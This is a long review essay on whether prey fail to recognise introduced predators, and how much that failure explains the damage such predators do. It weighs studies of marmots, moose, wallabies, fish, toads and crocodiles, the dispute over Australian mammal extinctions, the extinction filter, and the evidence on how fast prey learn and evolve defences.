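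Wolves disappeared from Colorado in the 1930s, but the state's yellow-bellied marmots, a kind of large ground squirrel, still live with coyotes, foxes and other predators. In *A test of the multipredator hypothesis*, Blumstein, Ferando and Stankowich (2009) unveiled life-size photographs of animals to 24 wild marmots, 20 metres from their food. Each marmot saw two of four predators and a small African antelope, which was unfamiliar but harmless. In the first 15 seconds, the marmots spent more time hiding from the wolf than from the coyote or the antelope. They watched the mountain lion intently, often standing upright. Both reactions make sense because wolves hunt in groups, while a mountain lion hunts alone and may give up once its prey has seen it.

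Size alone cannot explain this pattern, because the wolf and the mountain lion were about equally large. A simple resemblance to coyotes cannot explain it either, because the marmots hid less from coyotes. However, a marmot that took the wolf for a very big coyote might have behaved the same way, in which case the archetype hypothesis would explain the pattern equally well. The evidence is also thin, because only about 12 marmots saw each predator, and hiding did not differ significantly across the five pictures when the researchers tested them all together.

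Defences can also survive in part. Blumstein, Daniel and colleagues (2000) found that tammar wallabies from an island without mammalian predators since the last ice age responded to the sight of predators but not to their sounds. Tammars with this history also tried to escape from stuffed foxes but ignored the smell of foxes. The visual response extended to foxes and cats, which their ancestors had never met. Carthey and Blumstein attribute its survival to the other kinds of predator on such islands, since tammars on an island with no predators at all lost it.

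A recoverable template is a dormant ability to recognise a predator, which becomes active after some experience. The usual example is the elk of Yellowstone National Park, which quickly regained their defences after wolves returned. Losing a calf to a predator may be enough to activate the template in a cow elk. Ordinary learning would look much the same to an observer, so to show that a template exists, researchers would need to find that prey learn to fear an old enemy faster than an equally conspicuous new one. Carthey and Blumstein also say that nobody knows how far templates for old predators extend to new ones.

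### Why prey make mistakes in both directions

Prey cannot directly observe whether another animal is dangerous, so they respond to cues that have been associated with danger in the past. Sih and colleagues distinguish cues that only particular predators give off from general ones, such as chemicals from injured prey or the approach of any large object. Prey that rely on specific cues waste little time on false alarms but miss a predator that lacks those cues. Relying on general cues leads prey to react to harmless animals too, as when some aquatic animals avoid the smell of any fish. Some prey respond only when two cues occur together, such as the smells of a predator and of injured prey, so they miss an attacker that provides only one.

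A small detail can keep prey from recognizing an unfamiliar predator. Black-tailed deer in North America reacted to models of a tiger and a puma, their native predator, but not to a model leopard, possibly because its spots break up the outline of its body.

Griffin and colleagues point out that an animal that has learned to fear predators will soon lose that fear if harmless animals keep triggering it. It therefore helps an animal to generalise its fear from one predator to others, but not so broadly that it also fears harmless animals.

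How general a cue prey should use depends on whether missing a predator or fleeing a harmless animal does them more harm. Sih and colleagues expect prey to use specific cues where they can easily escape at the last moment, or where food is scarce and far from shelter, and general cues where they rarely escape once an attack has begun. Carthey and colleagues add that prey are more likely to miss a new predator if their familiar ones were always easy to tell from harmless animals. Cues that identify familiar predators very accurately can therefore fail completely with a new one.

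A predator can also resemble something harmless, which may be the raccoons' problem. A python looks like other snakes, which have almost never been a danger to raccoons, so the resemblance may reassure a raccoon even though it warns a cotton rat. Other predators may conceal the cue that would warn their prey. In *A wolf in sheep's clothing* (Bohenek, 2022), fear of active predators changed prey growth more than fear of hidden ambush predators did. Bohenek takes this as further evidence for chemical camouflage, in which prey fail to smell the predator.

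### When the old response does not work

Prey that recognise an unfamiliar predator respond with a defence that evolved against other predators, and it may not work. European water voles innately fear the introduced American mink and retreat into their burrows, but female mink are small enough to follow them in. New Zealand mudsnails, themselves invaders in North America, hide under rocks when they smell crayfish. This protects them from fish, but crayfish often live under rocks. Sih and colleagues regard this as the worst case, because the prey bear the burden of a defence and die anyway.

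A less specialised response may transfer better to unfamiliar predators. Moving less, for example, makes most predators less likely to find an animal, even if it is never the best defence against any one of them. A specialised response can expose an animal to another predator, as when mayflies escape stoneflies on a stream bed by swimming up into open water, where fish eat them.

Old experience protects prey from a new predator only if the predator gives off a cue that the prey already treat as dangerous and their response to it works against the new way of hunting. Cotton rats clearly treat a python cue as dangerous. Their response also seems to work, at least in part, since their numbers in mainland Florida appear stable. Pythons do eat cotton rats, however, and researchers have linked pythons to the decline of another rodent, the Key Largo woodrat.

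## How much of the damage comes from failed recognition

Ecologists often merge the claim that introduced predators do exceptional harm with the claim that they do it because prey fail to recognise them. The evidence for the first claim is a good deal stronger than the evidence for the second. Pythons eat cotton rats even though the rats fear them, so some of the harm that introduced predators do would continue even if every prey animal recognised them on sight.

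Cox and Lima called prey naiveté a "widely accepted but little studied ecological truism" in 2006. Researchers have tested it much more since then, but it is still often the default explanation. *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues* suggests that naiveté may explain why invasive predators have been so devastating, even though the native reptiles it studied changed how they fed when they smelled such predators.

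### The evidence of harm

Salo, Korpimäki and colleagues (2007), in *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations*, pooled 80 field experiments, 45 of them replicated. In each one, researchers changed the number of predatory mammals or birds and measured the effect on vertebrate prey. Introduced predators had a larger effect than native ones. But prey counts measure only the harm a predator does, not whether the prey recognised it.

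Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, object that four articles about poison-baiting in Australia drove the comparison's result for introduced predators, and that those articles had no data on predator numbers. In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance*, which pooled British studies, every native predator was a bird and every non-native one was a mammal, so the non-native predators may have done more damage because they were new or because they were mammals.

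Paolucci et al. (2013) also found that introduced species suppress native ones more than native enemies do, using data that included herbivores as well as predators. The best-known global count comes from Doherty and colleagues (2016). *Open border ecosystems* reports that they implicated invasive predators in the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. Most of these judgements rest on observation, not experiment. Wallach and Lundgren calculate that the assessment had no evidence for 29 of the 38 species it attributed to foxes, or for 46 of the 54 it attributed to cats.

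Even where predators clearly did the damage, it can be hard to tell why their prey were vulnerable. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* describes the most vulnerable species as island animals and plants with little experience of mammalian predators or herbivores and nowhere to escape. Island species usually have both disadvantages, so we cannot tell from their losses which one mattered more.

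### The dispute over Australia's mammals

At least 40 Australian mammal species have died out since Europeans colonised the continent in 1788, more than a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. Most conservation biologists blame cats and red foxes. Cats arrived with the colonists and now live across the whole continent. People introduced foxes in the 1870s, and they now occupy about 70% of it.

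Wallach and Lundgren objected that the consensus relied on expert opinion, so they looked for the underlying data and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. They did not set out to clear cats and foxes of blame.

They first compared the last confirmed records of 164 lost populations with maps of the predators' spread. For 43.6% of the populations whose loss others had blamed on foxes, they could not confirm that foxes had arrived before the population disappeared. The figure for cats was 19.6%, nearly always because the dates were uncertain. Only 1.2% of the populations were last recorded before the earliest estimate of the cats' arrival.

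Wallach and Lundgren then searched for field studies of each threatened species. For 76% of the species that others had linked to foxes, and 80% of those linked to cats, they found no supporting study with data on both predator and prey numbers. They also pooled 45 data sets on the abundance of predators and threatened mammals. Places with more foxes had fewer threatened mammals, but there was no clear pattern over time, and they found no negative correlation with cats. They wrote that they do not know what caused the extinctions.

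Woinarski, Legge and 24 colleagues reject this conclusion in their reply, *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026). They argue that a species' last record is a poor guide to when it died out, because few collectors visited the areas where many of these animals lived. First Nations people who lived there often knew of animals that survived long after the last specimen was collected, but only 9 of the 178 dates in Wallach and Lundgren's data came from their accounts.

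Woinarski and colleagues also reanalysed the dates. They estimated that the last record came on average 41 years after cats arrived (plausible range 35 to 48 years) and 4 years after foxes arrived (range 2.5 years before to 11 years after). Only two valid records predated the cats, and both were undated remains to which Wallach and Lundgren had assigned the dates 1788 and 1789.

The result for cats removes an objection, but it is weak evidence that cats were to blame. Livestock, rabbits and land clearing also came with European settlement, so losses several decades later would fit those causes too. The range for foxes includes zero, so the data cannot show whether foxes usually arrived before or after the last record. Woinarski and colleagues suggest that cats had already removed the vulnerable populations, or that foxes removed them too quickly for the records to show a gap. In New South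 Wales, bettongs (small relatives of kangaroos) did vanish from each district within five years of the foxes' arrival, but the average gap doesn't favor foxes as the cause. For both predators, the true gaps are probably longer than the estimates, because animals usually outlive their last record and predators usually arrive before anyone notices them.

Correlations between predator and prey numbers are hard to interpret for a different reason. In the Australian desert, both increase after rain, and cats gather where prey is plentiful. Predators could therefore be destroying a prey population even though predators and prey tend to be common in the same places and years.

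Islands provide better evidence. Woinarski and colleagues describe four pairs of closely related mammals that disappeared from their entire mainland range. In each pair, one species survived because it also lived on islands that cats and foxes had not reached. For example, the greater stick-nest rat survived on the Franklin Islands, but the lesser stick-nest rat had no island population and died out. Cats and foxes had invaded the mainland ranges uniformly, while other threats varied widely between places. On St Francis Island, settlers released cats to destroy a small marsupial that came into the homestead for scraps, and the cats wiped it out.

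Wallach and Lundgren call the evidence from islands and fenced reserves compelling, but point out that these places differ from the mainland in other ways, and that prey may also increase when people exclude native predators. They find it more persuasive that extinctions seem to be concentrated among mammals of the size that cats and foxes hunt, and know of no competing explanation for this.

They also doubt that foxes and cats would keep hunting a species as it became rare, since predators normally switch to more common prey. Woinarski and colleagues answer this well. Foxes that broke into fenced reserves killed 36% to 77% of the burrowing bettongs, even when rabbits were 700 times as numerous. Predators sometimes kill far more than they eat. Abundant rabbits can also sustain foxes that then kill the last bettongs.

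Woinarski and colleagues have the stronger case about the mainland extinctions as a whole. Wallach and Lundgren are right that the evidence for many individual species is thin, and Woinarski and colleagues list nine extinctions with other clear causes. The reply's remark that Wallach and Lundgren's view has "little or no credibility" among conservation managers does not help, because they had objected to the reliance on expert agreement.

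Wallach and Lundgren also conflate harm with failed recognition, but in the opposite direction from most ecologists. They treat the lack of evidence that prey are naive as a weakness in the case that predators cause extinctions. But a predator can wipe out even prey that recognise it, so evidence against naiveté is only weak evidence that the predator didn't cause an extinction.

### Whether prey recognise introduced predators today

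*Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020) pooled 40 studies of how prey respond to introduced predators. Prey in the sea and in fresh water were naive overall, but prey on land were not. Naiveté was strongest when the predator had no native relative in the same genus, and it faded over roughly 200 generations.

These results only partly match the predictions of Cox and Lima, who, as *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* notes, expected marine prey to be less vulnerable than freshwater prey. The results also fit poorly with the idea that failed recognition causes most of the harm. If it did, introduced species should do much more extra damage in water, where prey are naive, than on land, but Paolucci et al. found no such difference.

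In *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, Wallach, Ramp and colleagues examined the narrower question of whether prey are still naive after living with an introduced predator for some time. They pooled 134 experiments from 26 studies of 36 small mammal species. Each compared how wild animals reacted to a predator's scent and to a control, such as no scent or the scent of a plant-eater. The average difference was 0.6 standard deviations for both introduced and native predators, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.9 in each case. On this scale, 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

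The results of the two meta-analyses are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Neither found that land animals were naive overall, and Wallach and colleagues did not examine aquatic animals. The meta-analyses differ on whether an introduced predator's similarity to native ones matters. Wallach and colleagues found no effect of evolutionary distance or of differences in size, diet and hunting style, but their plausible ranges for both effects were wide, so the data do not rule out the effect Anton and colleagues found.

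The choice of animals explains much of the remaining difference. Wallach and colleagues included only free-living animals born where the predator already lived. They excluded captive animals, animals in fenced reserves and animals that people had moved from elsewhere, which are the most likely to be naive. They accept that prey can be naive at first contact, and cite moose that were easier to kill when wolves and bears first returned after decades of absence. They reject the claim that prey remain naive for many generations. Carthey, who has studied naiveté in Sydney's bandicoots, co-wrote both this meta-analysis and Woinarski and colleagues' reply. One can consistently hold that foxes destroyed much of Australia's wildlife and that the surviving animals now recognise them.

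The experiments also measured wariness, not survival. An animal that becomes more alert after smelling a fox has noticed something but may still run the wrong way or too slowly. The shore crabs in Papacostas and Freestone's study, for example, noticed a predator in the laboratory but did not survive on the seabed.

Wooster's comparison of desert mammals in Australia, Israel and North America has the same limitation. Animals in all three regions were more vigilant near fox droppings than near those of a plant-eater. The Australian animals also spent less time at the food trays when they smelled fox, while those elsewhere spent more. But fox scent did not reduce the number of peanut pieces that animals ate in any region. Because the amount eaten did not reflect fear even where foxes are native, it could hardly have shown whether Australian prey were less afraid. Wooster observed animals carrying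 peanuts away, perhaps to eat them somewhere safer.

Wooster then combined these results with earlier work, for a total of 80 experiments on 27 species, and again found no clear difference between the foxes' native and introduced ranges. Wooster acknowledges that Australian mammals might still be worse at escaping a live fox.

### The extinction filter

The most vulnerable populations have already died out, so researchers today can test only the descendants of survivors. This bias is called the extinction filter.

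Suppose foxes reach a region with 20 prey species, of which 8 recognise them and 12 do not. Over the next century, foxes exterminate 1 of the 8 and 10 of the 12. A researcher who then tests the 9 remaining species will find that 7, or 78%, recognise foxes, up from 40% when the foxes arrived, although no species has learned anything in the meantime. The researcher could reasonably conclude that failed recognition is a minor problem there, even though it was involved in 10 of the 11 extinctions.

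The same process can operate within a species, when foxes kill the individuals or local populations that do not recognise them. Wooster thinks the species that failed to recognise foxes probably went extinct, leaving those that did. Woinarski and colleagues also apply the filter to predator control, arguing that removing foxes from an area cannot help the most vulnerable species recover if it has already disappeared from there.

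The filter makes tests on survivors less informative, but it is not evidence that the extinct species were naive. They might have recognised foxes and died out because they bred too slowly or had nowhere to hide. If ecologists explain every negative result by saying that the naive animals are already dead, the hypothesis becomes impossible to refute.

Threatened species can provide a partial test, because they are probably more like the species that died out. The little evidence there is does not show that they are less wary than other species. Only one study of a threatened species met Wallach and colleagues' criteria, and it found that bilbies (burrowing marsupials) responded to the scent of cats. Wallach and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which threatened and non-threatened Australian mammals responded equally strongly to introduced predators, although the sample was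 small.

A better test would start when a predator arrives, before it has removed any prey. Few such tests exist. *Knocking on Heaven's Door* notes that researchers have rarely tested naiveté in island prey, and then only hundreds or thousands of years after the predator's introduction.

### What recognition alone would leave unsolved

To measure how much damage comes from failed recognition, researchers need to expose prey with and without the right defence to the same predator. Papacostas and Freestone's clam experiment came close to this. Crabs ate twice as many clams when the clams failed to dig deeper, so the missing defence accounted for about half of the deaths in those tanks. The experiment tested one predator and one kind of prey for a single day, so the figure does not apply to predators in general.

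Even a reliable figure for deaths would not show how much of a population's decline the prey could prevent by recognising the predator. A hypothetical population of 100 animals produces 40 young a year and loses 20 animals to causes other than predation. An introduced predator kills 30 a year if the prey do not recognise it, and 15 if they do. The table shows the population's yearly change in this case and four variations.

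| Situation | Without recognition | With recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −10 | +5 |
| Twice as many predators | −40 | −10 |
| Predator defeats the prey's response | −10 | −10 |
| Prey produce 25 young instead of 40 | −25 | −10 |
| Little cover, so recognition cuts kills only to 25 | −10 | −5 |

In the starting case, the population survives if the prey learn to recognise the predator, but it would also survive if the number of predators were halved. Since either change is enough, it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the decline. In the other four cases, the population keeps shrinking even after the prey learn to recognise the predator.

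**Predator numbers.** Introduced prey can keep predators numerous while native prey disappear, as happened on Guam. In the mathematical model in *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system*, a new prey species that successfully establishes itself always increases the number of predators, which leaves fewer of each surviving native prey species. Rabbits probably have this effect in Australia. After a rabbit virus escaped in 1995, rabbit numbers collapsed, cats and foxes declined, and some threatened desert mammals became more widespread and abundant. This recovery did not require the native mammals to get better at recognising predators, although the loss of the rabbits may also have left them more plants to eat and hide in.

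Killing dingoes may also have allowed foxes and cats to do more damage. Wallach and Lundgren still find this persuasive, but consider it even less certain than the claim that foxes and cats cause extinctions. If predator numbers are the main problem, prey that recognise each predator may still meet too many, and will lose feeding time avoiding them.

**Hunting skill.** If an attacker is more capable than the defender, recognising it may provide only a warning. The Down To Earth commentary *feral cats and foxes really have driven many Australian mammals to extinction* describes the two predators as "extraordinarily capable". Wallach and colleagues disagree. They write that no evidence has emerged that introduced predators of this size are exceptional hunters, and that most native prey seem physically able to escape them. Faria et al. (2025) looked at a wider range of species and found support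 for the idea that non-native species consume more than native ones, with the largest differences among molluscs and herbivores. A large appetite would make an introduced species destructive even if its prey were not naive.

Cats also do harm without hunting. They are the only animals in which the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can complete its life cycle, and it kills or disables many Australian mammals. Fleeing from a cat does not protect an animal from parasites the cat has already left behind.

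**Slow breeding.** Species that produce few young can't replace even moderate losses. Recognizing predators would reduce deaths, but the population would still decline if the remaining deaths outnumbered births. Woinarski and colleagues point out that prey can withstand more predation where food is abundant, because they breed and survive better. For a slow breeder, better recognition may only delay extinction unless something else also reduces the losses.

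**Lost cover.** Recognising a predator does little for an animal that has nowhere to hide. Woinarski and colleagues cite growing evidence that managing fire and grazing to keep ground cover thick may allow vulnerable mammals to survive alongside cats and foxes. Mongabay's *invasive predators more harmful to biodiversity than native predators* (2007) quotes Salo and colleagues' suggestion that Australia, being so large, had more room for refuges, which may have saved some species from extinction. But they add that refuges resemble islands, and prey in them are especially vulnerable if an introduced predator gets in.

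## How fast recognition is learned

Some prey learn to fear an unfamiliar predator overnight, while others seem not to have adjusted after two decades of attacks. The speed of learning depends largely on whether any of the prey survive or witness an attack and can tell what caused the harm.

### One pairing can be enough

When a predator bites a fish, the damaged skin releases chemicals that other fish of the same species treat as a sign of danger. Biologists call these chemicals alarm cues. A fish that smells an alarm cue together with an unfamiliar odour will later react to the odour alone. The fish can learn this without any inborn knowledge of the new predator, because its reaction to alarm cues is inborn.

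Wisenden, Anderson and colleagues tested this in *Acquired predator recognition via epidermal alarm cues but not dietary alarm cues* (2023) with pupfish, small fish that live in isolated desert springs and streams near Death Valley, mostly without large predatory fish. They trained each of 48 pupfish once. One group smelled largemouth bass that had eaten earthworms, together with an extract of pupfish skin. A second group smelled the same bass with plain water instead of the extract. The third group smelled bass that had eaten pupfish, to test whether the digested remains also worked as a warning.

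One or two days later, the researchers added the odour of worm-fed bass to every tank. The fish that had smelled the skin extract moved less than either other group, and stayed lower in the water than those given plain water. Both changes make a fish harder to find. The fish learned little or nothing from the odour of bass that had eaten pupfish.

The method fails with the Pahrump poolfish, an endangered species from the same deserts. In earlier work, Wisenden and colleagues found that poolfish do not react even to the damaged skin of other poolfish, so they cannot learn from the cue.

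Learning can also vary within a species. Polo-Cavia, Arribas and colleagues (2023), in *Widespread learned predator recognition to an alien predator across populations*, studied spadefoot toads in Spain, where fish farming introduced the American red swamp crayfish in the early 1970s. They collected eggs from six populations and raised 404 tadpoles in the laboratory, so none had met a crayfish. About half spent a night in water containing crayfish odour and an extract of crushed tadpoles, and the rest were exposed to the odour alone. The next day, the researchers measured how much each tadpole moved in clean water and in water that smelled of crayfish.

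Tadpoles from two populations recognised the crayfish without training, and those from three populations learned to. At least one population did neither. The southern populations, in the region that crayfish invaded first, all learned about equally well, while the central ones differed. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, tadpoles that had learned the odour also survived better with live crayfish.

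### Learning from another animal's death

Suppose a new predator kills four out of five animals the first time it attacks them. If each of the 20 animals in a group has to learn from an attack on itself, 16 will die and 4 will learn to recognize the predator. If the other 19 witness the first death and learn from it, only 1 will die. Fish can learn this way even without seeing the attack, because alarm cues are chemicals that spread through the water.

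Land animals can learn about predators by watching each other. The review *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals* (Arbon, Boogert and colleagues, 2025) describes tammar wallabies that learned about unfamiliar predators from the reactions of trained companions. It also describes young captive prairie dogs that saw models of predators before their release. Those that trained alongside an experienced adult female became more appropriately wary than those that trained alone, and later survived about as well as prairie dogs raised in the wild.

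Animals learn to fear some dangers more easily than others. Rhesus monkeys readily learn to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but do not learn to fear flowers that way. A predator that resembles nothing dangerous in a species' past may therefore be harder to learn about, even with a good teacher. Arbon and colleagues add that copying others is useful only while conditions stay similar to those in which the others learned. It is also unclear how often animals trained in captivity pass on what they learned to young born in the wild.

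### Moose that learned from losing a calf

Wolves and grizzly bears had been missing from the southern Yellowstone region for at least 50 years when they began to return. The biologist Joel Berger compared the moose there with moose in Alaska, which had always lived with both predators. The Geophysical Institute's *Of Moose, Ravens, and Memories of Sharp Teeth* describes how Berger's team played adult females recordings of sounds that included wolf howls, raven calls and, for comparison, running water. Ravens feed on animals that wolves have killed, so their calls may mean that wolves are near.

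Alaskan moose raised their heads when they heard ravens, but moose in Wyoming rarely did. Wong's *A Show of Moose Smarts* reports that, across the sounds and smells Berger tested, moose from areas without predators were six times less likely to recognise a predator's cues.

This inexperience was dangerous once predators returned. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) found in *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* that brown bears returning to parts of Scandinavia killed adult moose at disproportionately high rates. But in the Yellowstone region, mothers that lost calves to wolves became hypersensitive to wolf howls. Berger and colleagues concluded that moose populations that had gone 50 to 130 years without dangerous predators could adjust within a single generation, which should end fears of local extinctions.

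The evidence does not fully support that reassurance. Wolves have long preyed on moose, so the loss of a calf may have reactivated a dormant ability (a recoverable template) instead of teaching the mother something new. Berger told Wong that the means of avoiding predators seemed to be "already in place". He later cautioned in *Carnivore repatriation and holarctic prey* (Berger, 2007) that results for returning predators might not apply to alien ones. Moose mothers are also well placed to learn, since a mother can lose a calf and survive to protect the next one.

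### Moose that kept running

Wolves came back to south-central Scandinavia in the early 1980s, after about a century of near absence. Sand, Wikenros and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation*, found no sign that moose had become harder to kill, even in territories where wolves had lived for up to 21 years. They reconstructed hunts from radio-collar data and 3,400 km of wolf tracks followed in the snow. The table shows some of the comparisons with Alaska and Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, from Wikenros's *The Return of the Wolf* (2011).

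| | Scandinavia | Alaska | Isle Royale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chased moose that wolves killed | 26% | 5–13% | 3–8% |
| Moose that stood and faced the wolves | 6–8% | 56% | 32–40% |
| Yearly mortality from large predators | under 5% | 50–80% | over 58% |
| Moose population shot each year | 25–40% | under 5% | none |

Differences in pack size, body size, moose density and snow depth did not explain the wolves' success. Scandinavian moose mothers were also passive towards people. When researchers picked up newborn calves by hand, mothers defended them in only 2 of 131 captures. In North America, researchers normally needed a helicopter to keep the mother away.

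Sand and colleagues blame hunting by people. Scandinavian hunters often use a dog to find a moose and hold it in place by barking until they can shoot it. Standing its ground is a moose's best defence against wolves, but it gets the moose killed by these hunters. Generations of hunting could therefore have removed the moose most inclined to stand and fight.

*Physiological and behavioural responses of moose to hunting with dogs* notes that Swedish hunters must shoot a calf before its mother, so a long-lived female may have learned from such losses to flee. None of the moose in the study confronted the dog or the hunter.

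This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between continents that differ in many other ways. Hunting is also less dominant than it was. Sand later estimated that hunters killed 17.5% of moose each year in Scandinavian wolf territories, while wolves and bears together killed about 11%. In Alaskan studies that *Quantifying large carnivore predation relative to human harvest on moose* cites, predators took 31% to 41% and hunters 2% to 6%. Predators now kill more moose than hunters do where Scandinavian bears are numerous. If hunting prevents moose from adjusting, they should adjust first in those places.

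Scandinavian moose have so far shown little sign of changing their behaviour in response to wolves. Wikenros, Balogh and colleagues (2016), in *Mobility of moose*, tracked 26 female moose in Sweden and found that the risk from wolves had no important effect on how fast or how directly they moved. However, only 104 of the recorded positions were within about a kilometre of a wolf. *Behavioral effects of wolf presence on moose habitat selection* likewise reports little evidence that Scandinavian prey change their behaviour in the habitats where predators are most dangerous, although it mentions one study that reached a different conclusion.

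The American and Scandinavian results conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different steps of a defence. Berger tested whether moose responded to signs of a predator, and Sand and colleagues measured what happened once wolves attacked. A Swedish moose may recognise a wolf but run when it should stand, which would be level 2 naiveté. More experience of wolves would correct this only if it also changed the response.

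The human hunters in the same forests adjusted much faster. Wikenros found that the number of moose they shot fell by 44% in areas that wolves had newly occupied, against 20% in comparable areas without wolves. The change began in the first hunting season, and Wikenros attributes it to awareness of the wolves rather than a fall in moose numbers. The hunters could act on news of a new competitor without waiting to suffer losses.

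### Training animals before release

Conservationists use the same kind of pairing to prepare captive-raised animals for the wild. *Survival benefits of antipredator training in captive-reared salmon* (Klemme, Hyvärinen and Karvonen, 2025) describes two experiments with young Atlantic salmon and pike, only one of which showed a benefit.

In the successful experiment, researchers divided 640 one-year-old salmon into eight groups and trained four of the groups. On three consecutive days, they put a live pike and four freshly killed salmon into a cage in each training tank for ten minutes. The other groups saw only a clean net. Each group then spent a week in an outdoor stream with four pike, which could not follow the salmon into the shallow section.

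Pike ate 161 of about 470 salmon in the six streams that the researchers analysed. Trained fish had a 38% lower risk of dying, probably because they were less likely to enter the pikes' section. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three streams of trained fish and three of untrained fish.

The other experiment gave two-year-old salmon only two lessons, using pike-scented water and dead salmon. Untrained fish already avoided pike, so there was little left to teach them. When the pike was caged, untrained salmon cut the time they spent near it by 77%, and trained salmon by only 23%. The lessons may have got the trained fish used to the smell. Both groups avoided free-swimming pike, which ate just 5 of 54 salmon, too few to show whether training improved survival.

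Training has also shown promise with western ringtail possums, tree-living marsupials from the south-west of Australia. Aston, in *Research shows rehabilitated possums making successful return to wild*, reports that a team followed 143 rehabilitated possums after their release, and that foxes were 78% less likely to kill the possums the team had trained to avoid them. South West NRM's *Improving possum rehabilitation outcomes* reports a rise in survival from 6% to 77%, but attributes this to fox control as well as training. The 78% figure is the better guide to the effect of training, but it isolates that effect only if trained and untrained possums faced similar numbers of foxes.

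Some animals do not respond to training. Arbon and colleagues describe northern quolls that had lost their fear of dingoes while living on an island without them. Trainers showed the quolls a live dingo and gave them an electric shock, but the quolls did not learn to fear the dingo.

Researchers rarely check whether training keeps animals alive. Rowell, Magrath and Magrath (2020), in *Predator-awareness training in terrestrial vertebrates*, found 40 studies on 29 species. The great majority reported that training changed the animals' behaviour, but few explicitly measured survival after release. Klemme and colleagues found only four earlier studies that measured the survival of trained fish in natural or semi-natural conditions, of which two found a benefit and two found no difference. Behaviour is a poor substitute for survival data. In the first salmon experiment, training changed how the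 fish reacted to a caged pike but not to one that could eat them.

Other researchers let animals live alongside real predators. Scientific American reported that bettongs exposed in this way had learned to flee from cats and people. Moseby (2024) cites several studies in which such exposure improved survival after release. This training is more realistic, but some animals may die during it.

### When the first mistake is fatal

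The cane toad, which people brought to Australia in 1935 to control pests, kills the predators that eat it. Most Australian predators did not evolve alongside such toads and die within minutes of trying to swallow one, so they have no chance to learn to avoid them. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that yellow-spotted monitors, a kind of large lizard, declined by more than 90% in places.

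Predators can learn from a smaller dose. According to *Taking the bait*, those that eat a little toad flesh or a small live toad become sick, then avoid toads and survive better. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) applied this to wild freshwater crocodiles in north-western Australia in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. They removed the most poisonous parts from dead toads, injected the rest with a chemical that causes nausea, and hung the baits just above the water for five nights.

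Across the four baited sites, crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the last. Fullness alone does not explain this drop. At one isolated pool, the share of toads they took fell from 96% to 26% between the first and last nights, while the share of chicken pieces fell only from 92% to 76%.

The best evidence on survival comes from Danggu Geikie Gorge, where toads arrived in 2019 and the baiting took place in September and October 2021. The table compares crocodile deaths there with those at a small unbaited site 5 km downstream. The percentages are shares of the estimated local population.

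| Year | Danggu (baited in 2021) | Unbaited site |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 deaths (33%) | – |
| 2020 | 63 deaths (30%) | 6 deaths (20%) |
| 2021 | 12 deaths, 3 of them after baiting | 8 deaths (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 deaths (11%) | 8 deaths (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report an immediate 95% fall in deaths, but this figure compares the three deaths after baiting with all deaths in the previous season. Nine crocodiles had died in 2021 before the baiting ended, far fewer than in 2020, so something else may also have reduced deaths. For instance, the most vulnerable crocodiles may already have been dead. Deaths stayed high at the unbaited site, which supports the baits as an explanation, but that was a single site with only about 22 crocodiles.

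The lesson also seems to fade. When the team baited another gorge for a second year, crocodiles took many of the baits at first and then lost interest faster than before. Ward-Fear and colleagues suggest that some had forgotten and needed a reminder, and they recommend several years of baiting. Once toads breed locally, predators may also learn from the many small ones, which make them sick without killing them.

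### What learning requires

Prey can learn from an attack only if a victim or witness survives, the harm is noticeable, the survivor can trace it to its cause, and the attacker strikes again in a similar way.

The first condition is not met when a lone predator eats an adult cane toad. Where some animals survive, they can change quickly. *The quick and the dead* (2025) describes an endangered mammal that conservationists had kept in havens, which are reserves or islands free of introduced predators. After release, animals from havens survived less well than others, but the survivors became almost as wary as animals that had never lived in one. Individual survivors became warier, so the deaths of the least wary animals cannot fully explain the improvement.

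Poolfish fail the second condition because they do not respond to any signal from an injured neighbour. Even obvious harm can be hard to trace to its source. Griffin and colleagues' wallabies, for example, learned less about the stuffed fox when the chase did not follow immediately. An animal that falls ill from a parasite left behind by a cat is even less likely to make the connection, since the cat may be long gone. A Swedish moose that loses a calf may have trouble learning about wolves if hunters also kill calves.

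The last condition fails when the next attack differs from the one the prey learned from. The possum researchers recovered radio collars from fox dens but also from inside a python, and fox training may be useless against pythons. Learning from one attack can even make a different attack more dangerous, as when a moose that has learned to run from hunters then runs from wolves. If an attacker changes both its cues and its methods each time, even prey that learn perfectly from each attack will be unprepared for the next.

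## How fast defences evolve and how fast they are lost

What an animal learns dies with it unless others copy its behaviour. A population can also change because animals that inherit a better defence survive more often and leave more young. This works even against a threat that kills on first contact, since no victim has to survive and understand the attack. But it takes generations, and the prey may die out first.

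### The estimate of 200 generations

The best-known estimate, by Anton and colleagues, is that prey may need an average of about 200 generations before they respond defensively to an introduced predator, or about 200 years for an animal with a one-year generation.

Anton and colleagues estimated the figure of 200 generations by comparing experiments on many kinds of prey, some of which had lived with the predator for much longer than others. They used the decline in naiveté over the generations to estimate when a defensive response would appear, and nobody followed a single population for that long. The figure is therefore an average across very different animals, and evolution is not the only possible reason for the trend. People introduced most of these predators within the last few centuries, so the prey with the most generations of exposure are probably short-lived species, which may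 differ from long-lived ones in other ways. The extinction filter could also produce such a trend, as naive populations die out.

Wallach and colleagues found no clear trend in small mammals. Wariness rose by an estimated 0.003 standard deviations per generation, with a plausible range from −0.008 to 0.014. Over 100 generations, that range would span a fall of 0.8 standard deviations to a rise of 1.4, so the result does not rule out a trend like the one Anton and colleagues found.

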